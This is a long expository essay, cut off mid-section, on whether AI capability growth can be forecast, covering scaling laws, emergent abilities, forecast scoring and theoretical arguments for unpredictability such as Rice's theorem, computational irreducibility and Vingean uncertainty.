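# How predictable is the growth of AI capabilities? Theoretical limits and the evidence on forecasting

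## What a capability forecast predicts and how its error is measured

A capability forecast states what AI systems will be able to do, and usually by when. Developers make forecasts before committing money to a large training run, governments use them to decide what rules they need, and economists use them to estimate effects on work and output. Forecasts range from how one planned model will do on one test to what the whole field will be able to do several years ahead. People disagree about how accurate these forecasts can be, and the disagreement is hard to settle without first separating the errors a better forecaster would avoid from those no forecaster could avoid.

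Nearly all the systems in question are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with random values for the parameters and gradually changes them to reduce the network's errors on examples. For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The pretraining loss is its average error at this task, calculated as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. In later stages, together called post-training, developers train the model to follow instructions or to reason at length.

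Training involves several random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. A computer can derive these choices from one number, the seed. Changing only the seed gives a somewhat different model from the same recipe.

### From training inputs to usefulness

Suppose a forecaster knows how much computing power and data a company will use to train its next model, and wants to predict what people will be able to do with it. The forecaster has to predict the pretraining loss from those inputs, the score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) from the loss, and usefulness in real work from the score. If the forecast includes a date, the forecaster must also estimate when someone will have the inputs and what methods they will have by then.

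Researchers understand the step from inputs to loss best. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a curve to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A/N^a is the penalty for having a model of finite size, and B/D^b is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. E, the irreducible loss, is the loss that would remain if both penalties were zero, since even an ideal predictor would make errors when a sentence can continue in more than one way. It is a lower limit on the model's error in predicting text, not on a person's error in predicting the model's performance. The constants E, A, B, a and b are fitted to data. A curve that relates loss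 or performance to training inputs is called a scaling law, and this one is usually called the Chinchilla law, after the model built with it.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters (N) and 1.4 trillion tokens (D), the formula gives a loss of about 1.97. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens requires a hundred times the compute. This lowers the loss to about 1.89, which means the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the right next token rises from about 14% to about 15%.

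Even such small differences matter. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted from their fits that Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, was four times too large for its compute budget and should have been trained on four times as much data. They then used the same compute to train Chinchilla with those changes, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests. This result supported the law before anyone relied on it. However, the law covers only pretraining, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use.

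Predicting a benchmark score from loss is harder. A fall in loss from 1.97 to 1.89 does not show whether the model can now fix a particular kind of software bug. For multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that the calculations that turn a model's raw probabilities into an accuracy figure weaken the relation between performance and compute.

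A good test score does not guarantee that a model will be useful. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between results on tests and results in practice. They cite a study in which AI help slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks, although the programmers believed it was making them faster. Technical progress may also fail to produce commercial value. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although its improvements were in line with the scaling laws.

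The same report estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so the hundredfold increase in the example would take a little under three years. Improved methods also reduce the compute needed for the same result, by an estimated factor of two to six each year. Over five years, that range compounds to between 32-fold and nearly 7,800-fold. Because the range is so wide, a forecaster who knew exactly how inputs translate into abilities could still get the date badly wrong.

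### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known statement of the gap between a smooth loss and uneven abilities. It argues that the loss of large models improves so regularly with compute, data and model size that a company can plan an investment around it. It also argues that specific abilities can appear abruptly, and that nobody could say beforehand which ones or when.

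Arithmetic is a clear example of an ability that improved sharply with model size. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was built in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter version did so 8% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. Gopher, another language model, showed a similar jump on a test of knowledge across many subjects, where guessing gives 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full-sized model scored 60%. Researchers later settled on the term "emergent capability" for an ability that is near zero in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones.

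Ganguli and colleagues compared the situation to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a given day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a language model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all tasks barely moves. The comparison does not explain why addition in particular should jump, and Ganguli and colleagues said the reason was unclear. The arithmetic figures also cannot show how sudden the rise was, because no model was measured between the one that scored 8% and the one that scored 80%, which was more than thirteen times larger. Researchers have since disagreed about how much of the abruptness comes from the models and how much from all-or-nothing scoring.

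The 2022 paper raised another difficulty that still applies. People can ask a language model to do almost anything, so an ability may go unnoticed until somebody thinks to test for it. The researchers gave language models short descriptions of criminal defendants and asked whether each would reoffend, a task they believe no language model should perform. Their largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm built for this task. Nobody had set out to give the model this ability, and no forecast covered it because no forecaster had thought to ask about it.

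### Why forecasts miss

Suppose a forecaster expects a future model to score 70% on a benchmark and it scores 55%. The error could come from randomness in the outcome, ignorance of the right forecasting model, noise in the measurement, or a change in the process being forecast.

The seed represents randomness in the outcome. A forecaster can be right about everything in the recipe and still miss because of an unlucky run. Ganguli and colleagues cite work on programs that learn to play Atari games, in which changing only the seed produced strongly different results. For pretraining loss, the scatter around the fitted curve is tiny, but experiments are needed to find out whether the same holds for particular abilities.

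Forecasters can easily underrate their ignorance of the right statistical model (the formula for the thing under study), because a wrong formula can look very precise. When Besiroglu and colleagues tried to reproduce the Chinchilla fit, they found that the fitting software had stopped too early, and the original team, Hoffmann and colleagues, confirmed this. The published range for one key exponent was 0.454 to 0.455. A range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500. The faulty constants implied an optimum of about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla used.

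The error from wrong constants also grows as the formula extrapolates further. The original and corrected formulas differ by about 0.05 in predicted loss at Chinchilla's size and by about 0.08 at a hundred times the compute. Correcting the constants may not be enough if the shape of the curve is wrong. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions for training runs left out of the fit got worse as the gap in compute between those runs and the fitted ones widened.

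Measurements would be noisy even if the model were known perfectly. A model that can correctly answer exactly half of all possible questions of a given type will typically score three or four percentage points away from 50% on a test of 200 of them. On a test of 2,000, the typical gap falls to about one point. When people grade the answers, their judgements also vary. Two careful teams can also get different scores from the same model because scores depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, surrounding software and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's performance.

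Forecasts can also fail because the process being forecast changes. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, collects cases in which people extrapolated from the AI of their day and new methods proved them wrong. In 2013, an influential economics paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne on which jobs computers could take over tied automation to what a programmer could spell out in rules. Within a decade, neural networks were doing many tasks for which nobody had written rules. A 2016 table of what AI could and could not do omitted programming, mathematics and image generation. Erdil concludes that extrapolation often works for the rate of progress on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but works badly for tasks it cannot do at all. For those, Erdil would reason from the resources the human brain needs. That approach is also very uncertain, since Erdil's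 estimate for human-level AI spreads the resources needed to find the right algorithm evenly over a range of at least fifteen powers of ten.

### Limits in principle and limits of cost

More money and effort would reduce some of this error. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines the unpredictability of an outcome, relative to a given budget of computing, data and time, as the average error of the best forecasting method that fits within that budget. A larger budget can only lower this error or leave it unchanged. If the error would fall to zero with unlimited resources, only a lack of resources limited the forecast. Any error that would remain is the irreducible forecast error, which is a limit in principle.

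Whether a limit on forecasting is practical or fundamental depends on what the forecaster is allowed to know. Someone who has the seed, the data and the exact software can find out what a training run will produce by carrying it out, provided the hardware repeats its arithmetic exactly. This takes as much compute and time as the run itself, so the limit is practical, although a forecast that arrives with the finished model is of little use. If nobody has chosen the seed yet, no amount of compute can determine the result, and the best possible forecast is a probability.

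More training runs and more test questions reduce the error from a wrong formula and a noisy test, so the main obstacle is cost, which is very high at frontier scale. A better-informed forecaster could foresee some changes in method, but others depend on discoveries that nobody has made.

### Scoring a probability

If the best possible forecast is a probability, grading it takes some care, because a forecaster who says 60% is never simply right or wrong. Meteorologists were the first to face this problem. Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that checking weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because people could not agree on a scale for how good a forecast was. The Brier score, in its common form for yes-or-no questions, is the squared difference between the stated probability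 and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

Now let the true probability be p and the stated one q. The event happens with probability p, so the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is the forecaster's own error, and it is zero when q equals p. The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on q, so it remains whatever the forecast is. With p = 0.6, a forecaster who knows the true probability still expects a score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Statisticians call this remaining part "aleatoric" and the part that better information could remove "epistemic". *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) sets out this split for a family of scoring rules.

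| True probability | Expected score, knowing it | Expected score, always saying 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.25 |

When the true probability is 60%, a forecaster who knows it improves the expected score by only 0.01 over one who always answers 50%. Luck affects scores far more than that, so it would take close to 400 independent questions of this kind for the better forecaster's expected lead to reach two standard errors.

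*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes how to split the average score over many questions into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. A forecaster is miscalibrated if, for example, the events given 80% happen only 60% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give different probabilities to events with different chances, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on how mixed the outcomes are overall. If half the questions are about events with a 90% chance and half about events with a 10% chance, someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and expects a score of 0.25. Someone who gives each event's true probability expects 0.09, which is the irreducible part of the score. The uncertainty term is larger, at 0.25 for both forecasters, because it measures how hard the questions are for someone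 who knows only the overall rate.

The wording of a question can change that irreducible part even if the AI and the forecaster's knowledge stay the same. Suppose the best available forecast for a model's benchmark score is 50%, give or take ten points. The answer to "Will it score above 50%?" is then equally likely to be yes or no, so the expected Brier score is 0.25 at best. The answer to "Will it score above 20%?" is almost certainly yes, so the expected score is close to zero. Two forecasters' Brier scores are comparable only if both answered the same questions.

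## Arguments that capabilities are unpredictable in principle

Several writers have argued that nobody could forecast AI capabilities reliably, however large the budget. Some of their arguments rest on theorems, but each theorem concerns something precisely defined, such as all possible programs or every decision a system makes. Forecasters usually want to predict something less demanding, such as a model's score on a benchmark.

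### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the checker's answer. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result in the early 1950s to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's outputs and that some programs have and others lack, such as printing the right answer to a given sum. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the proof builds on Turing's problem. For any program M, we can write a new program that first runs M and then, if M stops,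 prints the right answer. The new program prints the right answer exactly when M stops. A method that could always tell which programs print the right answer could therefore tell which programs stop, and Turing showed that no method can always do that.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) applies Rice's theorem to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as good performance on tasks drawn from a stated distribution, within stated resource limits. Majumdar concludes that no computable procedure can correctly certify which systems qualify. However, the theorem depends on programs that may run forever. If there are finitely many tasks, each with a time limit, an evaluator can measure a system's performance by running it.

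Majumdar also argues, without relying on computability, that a date for AGI has no definite meaning unless the forecaster specifies the tasks. Suppose a system counts as general if it fails at most 1% of tasks, and one system passes every task in a large collection. Replacing 2% of those tasks with ones the system fails would disqualify it, yet a random test of 100 tasks from the new collection has a 13% chance of containing none of the tasks it fails. This is a good objection to vague questions, but it does not apply to forecasts about a named benchmark, which already specify the tasks.

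Gumbau Mezquita, who writes about proving systems safe, accepts that a property of one fixed, finite system is decidable, although deciding it may take an impractical amount of computing. But no method can always determine whether a property holds for every possible finite system. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest avoiding the problem by building systems from components with proven properties and guaranteeing that the systems halt. Gumbau Mezquita objects that such a guarantee may not hold after a system modifies itself.

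That objection matters to someone who needs a proof of safety, but a capability forecaster needs only a good estimate. The systems being forecast also halt. A language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, its operators limit the number of tokens, and a training run ends after a planned number of steps. Azadi argues in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) that truly autonomous systems must behave in undecidable ways, but the proof assumes an agent that can pursue arbitrary goals and use its environment as the memory of a universal computer. According to a lemma in the same paper, questions about the behaviour of weaker machines are decidable.

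Undecidability does support one firm forecast about the limits of what models can do. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that any language model asked whether programs halt will be wrong about infinitely many of them.

### Shortcuts through a long computation

A forecast could be useless if it took as much computing as the training run. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its state after a million steps than to work through them all. If training is like this, the only way to learn what a model can do is to train it.

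Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* examines this idea using Wolfram's own examples, cellular automata. The automata it covers are rows of cells, each holding 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Some rules produce patterns that look random. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, and is therefore irreducible.

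The two physicists grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a summary value, and searched for a rule that governed the summaries. Running the original automaton and then summarising had to give exactly the same result as summarising first and then running the new rule. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 automata. Rule 146, for example, produces seemingly random patterns. If each block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the summaries follow rule 128, which soon settles into a steady state. Someone interested only in the larger structures can predict them without following the details.

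Some predictable summaries are not useful, though. One summary of rule 110 records only whether a certain five-cell pattern is present, and the rule never produces that pattern, so the answer is always no after the first step. The search found nothing for 16 automata, and Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. *Prediction* (2010) makes the same point about ordinary physics with the example of an office containing about 10²⁵ air molecules. The molecules' paths are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails, and the difficulty is to find the level of description at which simple patterns appear.

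Computer scientists have studied the same problem for gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang, 2018) constructs training data that make this procedure act as a general-purpose computer. A parameter value of +1 stands for true, −1 for false and 0 for a value not yet computed. The training examples copy, erase and combine these values, so that one pass through the data evaluates a logic circuit. The next pass feeds the circuit's output back in as its input.

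It follows that even a simple question, such as whether the first parameter ever becomes positive, is in general at least as hard to answer as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. These problems include working out who wins a generalised form of chess, and computer scientists widely believe that the hardest of them have no fast general solution. The result holds for neural networks with one hidden layer and for support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier.

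But the proof requires an adversary who chooses the data and their order. Even then, the parameters of the support vector machines as a whole end up close to a single best solution, and the error ends up close to that solution's error. An observer could predict roughly how well the classifier will do without being able to predict the small movements of its parameters.

*The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) also proves that finding a point where gradient descent would stop is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD ∩ PLS, for which nobody knows a fast general method. This result too is about the worst case, so neither proof shows that typical training runs are hard to predict. Developers also usually stop training when the budget runs out, whether or not gradient descent has reached such a point.

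Pretraining loss is a summary that follows a simple rule, since a formula with five constants predicts it closely. No theorem settles whether scores on particular benchmarks are also summaries of this kind, so only experiments can answer that question.

### Predicting something smarter than the forecaster

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* argues that people cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, because if they could, they would be that smart themselves. Anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. The article derives this principle from an exchange between the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the editor John Campbell, who rejected Vinge's attempt at a story about an intelligence greater than any human's and told him that nobody could write it.

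Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the principle into a proof by contradiction:

1. Assume that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

Someone could predict a system's decisions by running a copy of it without becoming smarter, which weakens the proof's step from the same decisions to the same intelligence. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) mark the proof as not fully rigorous and query the definition of "superhuman". The proof rules out only complete accuracy. Someone who predicts nine decisions in ten might get the most important one wrong and still be far less capable than the system. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical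 predictions can do better than chance.

The more important reply for capability forecasting is that forecasters usually don't need to predict a system's individual decisions. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would steer games towards positions that favoured it. Chess ratings can be used to forecast results without any information about moves. Under the standard formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 76%.

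A thought experiment on Arbital separates predicting a system's actions from predicting their outcome. An observer gives a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer's forecast for the next move is the same for both programs, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. An unexpected move is also probably a good one if Deep Blue makes it and a blunder if RandomBlue does. So people can know a good deal about a system's ability that is not contained in their predictions of its individual actions.

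This does not explain how to determine the ability of a system that nobody has built. A chess rating comes from past games, and a future model has not played any. Unpredictable actions can also make a capability forecast wrong. Yampolskiy discusses agents that win by strategies people could not have recognised as promising in advance. If such strategies exist, a forecast that a system will be unable to do something because no known method would work is much less reliable than a forecast that it will be at least as good as its predecessors. Some outcomes can still be excluded, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggests starting with those that the laws of physics forbid.

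### Discoveries nobody has made

Better methods have contributed a large share of AI progress, and Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, offered an argument that seems to put them beyond prediction. Popper was attacking historicism, the view that history has laws which allow people to foresee its course, and claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the outline from *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

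1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper defends the second premise by arguing that people cannot know today what they will only discover tomorrow. A researcher who could fully describe next year's best training algorithm would already have it. The argument is convincing as far as the content of a discovery goes, and it means that no forecast can fully describe the methods future developers will use.

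Popper's logical point does not apply to estimates of the rate of discovery, because knowing how often discoveries come does not amount to making one. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down in a year without knowing which ones. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* could estimate how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result without describing any method that researchers have not yet found.

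Estimates of progress are more accurate when it consists of many small discoveries than when it consists of a few large ones. If discoveries arrive independently at a steady average rate, a forecaster who expects 100 small ones over some period will typically be off by about 10. If the forecaster instead expects one large discovery, there is a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. The shift from hand-written rules to neural networks, which invalidated the 2013 forecasts about automation, was one such large change. For an ability that depends on one particular breakthrough, the best forecast may be a wide range of dates.

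The average rate may also change, for example if funding runs out or AI systems do more of the research. Popper warned separately that a trend is not a law and may end when the conditions behind it change. His warning justifies wide margins of error, but it applies to all extrapolation and does not prove that forecasting is impossible.

Popper's conclusion is also broader than his premises allow. Even if new knowledge strongly influences history, the parts of history that depend on old knowledge may still be predictable. A company that trains a larger model with an existing method does not need a new discovery to estimate the loss. Mises Wire mentions a similar defence of Karl Marx, one of Popper's targets, which holds that Marx was describing tendencies and did not make unconditional predictions. Scaling laws are also conditional, since they don't predict whether anyone will pay for the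 compute and data.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. If a respected group announces that AI systems will probably be able to carry out a particular kind of cyberattack within two years, developers may take precautions that make this less likely. The group could lower its forecast to allow for the precautions, but then developers would take fewer precautions, and the lower forecast would be wrong too. So it may seem that no published forecast could be right.

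The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered this objection in 1954, in "The Predictability of Social Events". Their idea was to look for a forecast that remains correct after people have reacted to it. Let f be the published probability of an event and p(f) its actual probability once people have read the forecast. The forecaster needs a value at which

p(f) = f

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. One must exist if p(f) changes continuously, without jumps. Because p(f) is a probability, it is at least 0 when f is 0 and at most 1 when f is 1. The difference p(f) − f therefore starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero, so it must equal zero for some f from 0 to 1.

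Suppose p(f) = 0.8 − 0.5f, so that every ten points of published probability lead to precautions that lower the real chance by five points. Publishing 80% makes the real chance 40%, and publishing 40% makes it 60%. The forecast matches the real chance at about 53%, where the expected Brier score is about 0.25, compared with 0.40 for publishing 80%. But a forecaster who always answers 50% also scores 0.25. Grunberg and Modigliani's argument shows that an accurate public forecast exists, but not that it will be informative.

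The guarantee that some published forecast will be accurate also depends on people's reactions changing smoothly with the forecast. Suppose regulators ban a technology whenever the published probability reaches 50%, and the chance is 20% with the ban and 70% without it. No published figure can then be right, because publishing 70% triggers the ban and lowers the chance to 20%, while publishing 20% avoids the ban and leaves the chance at 70%. In other cases there may be several fixed points, meaning forecasts that would be accurate if published. When optimistic forecasts attract investment, for example, a low forecast and a high one might each make themselves come true, and the mathematics doesn't determine which to publish.

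In practice, the forecaster must also estimate how people will react to the forecast, which is hard. This problem is probably greatest for prominent forecasts about the whole field. A company can largely avoid it by keeping its prediction for its next model private.

### Limits on predictors and learners

A process that always does the opposite of what is forecast can defeat any forecaster. Legg (2006), *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, uses this fact to study prediction in general, considering programs that predict the next digit of a sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits so far. For any such predictor, another program can generate a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, by running the predictor at every step and outputting the opposite digit. Predicting with probabilities does not help much, since the other program can output whichever digit the predictor assigns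 the lower probability.

The program that generates this sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor. Legg measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of roughly n or more. Powerful general predictors must therefore be complicated. Above a certain complexity, which Legg puts at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system, it is impossible to prove that a given predictor can learn every sequence up to that complexity.

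Nobody designed the history of AI capabilities to defeat a forecaster. Legg also shows that hard-to-predict sequences take an extraordinary amount of computing to produce. If the time needed to generate each digit is limited, one simple predictor eventually learns every such sequence. This predictor is useless in practice, because it tries every short program and its running time grows exponentially. It could also take a very long time to learn a sequence, and capability forecasters have only a few years of data. They are short of data and computing, while Legg's theorem assumes unlimited amounts of both.

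Learning without assumptions has a similar limit. The no-free-lunch theorems, which Brcic and Yampolskiy include in their survey, show that all methods of learning from examples do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. A forecaster who extends a scaling law assumes that the future resembles the past in some way. The theorems show that an assumption of this sort is necessary, but they don't show that it is false.

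Some results concern whether learning is possible at all. *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms* (Taylor, 2019) explains a proof by Shai Ben-David and others about a problem called estimating the maximum. A learner receives random samples from an unknown distribution over finitely many points and must name a finite set of points that contains most of the probability.

If the points are whole numbers, the learner can succeed by naming every number from 0 up to the largest one in the sample. With ten samples, the chance that this set misses more than a third of the probability is under 2%. This method fails for real numbers between 0 and 1, because the answer must be a finite set and even a short interval contains infinitely many of them. Ben-David and colleagues showed that the existence of a successful method for this case can be neither proved nor disproved from ZFC, the standard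 axioms of mathematics. It depends on how many sizes of infinity lie between the whole numbers and the real numbers, which the axioms do not determine. Taylor distinguishes this independence from undecidability in Turing's sense, which concerns what a machine can work out in finite time.

*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) gives another case. The learner sees only positive examples, as when medical records list people who have a disease but do not certify that others are free of it, and must choose a rule from a fixed collection. For one fairly simple collection, the ZFC axioms cannot settle whether a learner that makes no random choices can succeed. The difficulty disappears if the learner may choose at random, or if the set of possible examples is countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.

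The set of all finite texts is countable, so this difficulty cannot arise for language models. Both results also concern guarantees that must hold for every distribution in a large class. A forecaster predicting how one model will do on one test does not need such a guarantee.

### How far each argument reaches

None of these arguments alone rules out useful forecasts of ordinary benchmark scores, though some give conditions under which such forecasts would fail.

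| Argument | What is unpredictable | Does this include benchmark performance? |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | The behaviour of every possible program, by one general method | No, if the test is finite and has a time limit |
| Computational irreducibility | The exact state of some systems, without running them | Not shown; scores may follow simpler rules |
| Hardness of gradient descent | Details of training in the worst case | Not shown for ordinary training data |
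| Vinge's principle | Every decision of a smarter system | No, but unforeseen strategies can make forecasts too low |
| Popper's argument | The content of future discoveries | Only where the score depends on a particular discovery |
| Self-affecting forecasts | Outcomes that jump in response to a published forecast | Sometimes, if the forecast is public and influential |
| Legg's theorems | Sequences designed to defeat a given predictor | No |
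| Undecidable learnability | Whether a guaranteed method exists for some infinite problems | No |

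## Mathematical models of how smooth loss can hide sudden abilities

Several theories explain how a smoothly falling average loss can hide abrupt changes in particular skills. They differ on what a forecaster would need to know to predict when a particular skill will appear.

### Skills learned in order of usefulness

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text takes many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, such as the ability to continue a sequence of numbers. A network learns each quantum fully or not at all, and it learns the most useful ones first. A quantum is more useful the more often it helps to predict the next token. The theory assumes that this frequency follows a power law, so that for the k-th most useful quantum it is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant. In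 the simplest version, each prediction depends on one quantum, and every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it.

After a network has learned n quanta, its loss above the irreducible loss E is proportional to the total frequency of the quanta it has not learned:

L(n) − E ∝ 1/(n+1)^(α+1) + 1/(n+2)^(α+1) + … ≈ 1/(α n^α)

So the loss follows a power law as well. If α = 1, for example, usefulness is proportional to 1/k². A network that has learned 10 skills then has about 5.8% of its removable loss left, and one that has learned 100 has about 0.6%. When a network learns skill 50, its performance on predictions that need this skill improves in a single step, but the removable loss only falls from 1.228% to 1.204% of its starting value.

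A forecaster who had seen the early part of this loss curve could extend it from 10 skills to 100. But the curve would look the same whatever skill number 50 was, so predicting when a network will learn addition also requires knowing where addition comes on the list. If a network needs a fixed number of examples of each skill, the 50th skill takes 2,500 times as much data as the first and the 100th takes 10,000 times as much, so confusing the two would make a forecast of the data needed wrong by a factor of four. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating a skill's place on the list from how often it would help to predict the training text.

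They tested the theory on artificial data made up of 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Small networks learned each task abruptly and in roughly the expected order, while the average loss fell smoothly. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, went further and predicted when individual skills would appear. In their model, a skill's strength follows an S-shaped curve during training, at a speed proportional to the skill's frequency. They fitted one constant to a network learning a single skill, then used it to predict when each of five skills would appear in a network learning all five. This was a real forecast of sudden abilities, but the researchers had set the frequencies themselves and made the skills equally hard.

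*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to training that repeats the same text. Further passes add no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger network should depend on how much distinct text is available.

### Whether language divides into separate skills

To test whether real models behave this way, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia, a family of open language models in several sizes, on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. The theory can explain gradual improvement by supposing that these predictions depend on many quanta, but that assumption lets it fit almost any curve. Michaud and colleagues accept that it might be simpler to treat learning as gradual. Some of the sharp drops may also be noise, since they did not compare models trained with different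 random seeds at each size.

They then tried to identify the quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. Many of the groups corresponded to a recognisable skill. The loss curve implied that the size of the kth largest group should be proportional to 1/k^1.08. The measured exponent was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is consistent with the theory but is only weak evidence for it. An exponent of 1.08 would also make the list of skills far longer than in the example above. A network that had learned a million quanta would still have about 30% of its removable loss left.

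*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) provides better evidence for abrupt learning. The researchers tracked the loss on individual examples and split each change by the direction in which the parameters had moved. In a network learning to add three-digit numbers, this revealed the skill of carrying a digit, which they could not find by grouping the examples' ordinary loss curves. They found other hidden breakthroughs in a network trained on English. These results show that some learning is abrupt, but a method designed to look for breakthroughs cannot show that all of it is.

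A theory without quanta can also predict a smooth loss curve, so the curve alone is not evidence for them. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two properties of text to calculate how fast the loss falls with more data: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the exponents measured by training two types of language model on two collections of text. A forecaster could use it to predict the loss without taking a view on whether skills are discrete.

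### Progress that the loss does not show

The quantization model treats learning a skill as a single step and leaves out whatever happens before it. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies that earlier period using a puzzle called sparse parity. A network is trained on strings of n random bits, each labeled by whether the number of 1s in k fixed positions is odd or even. The network has to learn which k positions matter.

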